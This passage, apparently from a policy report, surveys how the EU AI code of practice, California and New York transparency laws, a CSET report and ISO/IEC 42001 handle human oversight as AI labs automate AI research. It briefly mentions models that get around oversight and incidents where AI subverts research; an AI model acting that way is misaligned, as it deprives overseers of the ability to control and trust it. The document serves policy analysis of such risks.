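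The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet a separate part of the Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to assess severe risks, including the loss of human control, throughout a model's life, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. A lab could meet these commitments using automated monitoring, because the code does not require a person to read or understand any particular share of the research.

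California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally and from models that get around oversight. Developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, takes a similar approach. Both laws require labs to describe their safeguards but let them decide how much human review to include.

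*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the first laws on transparency in frontier AI do not focus on how far labs have automated their research. The public learns about this almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They think good measures to start with would be the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI subverts research. Confidential reporting would give companies less reason to withhold figures that could help competitors, but if only totals were published, the public could not tell which lab had a problem.

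Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Its auditors check whether a company has management processes, not whether its staff understand their work. Regulators do certify the knowledge of some people in other industries, such as nuclear reactor operators. A reactor's designers can say what an operator needs to know because the physics is well understood. An examiner at an AI lab could similarly ask how the training code works, but nobody could yet write the correct answers to questions about why the resulting model behaves as it does.
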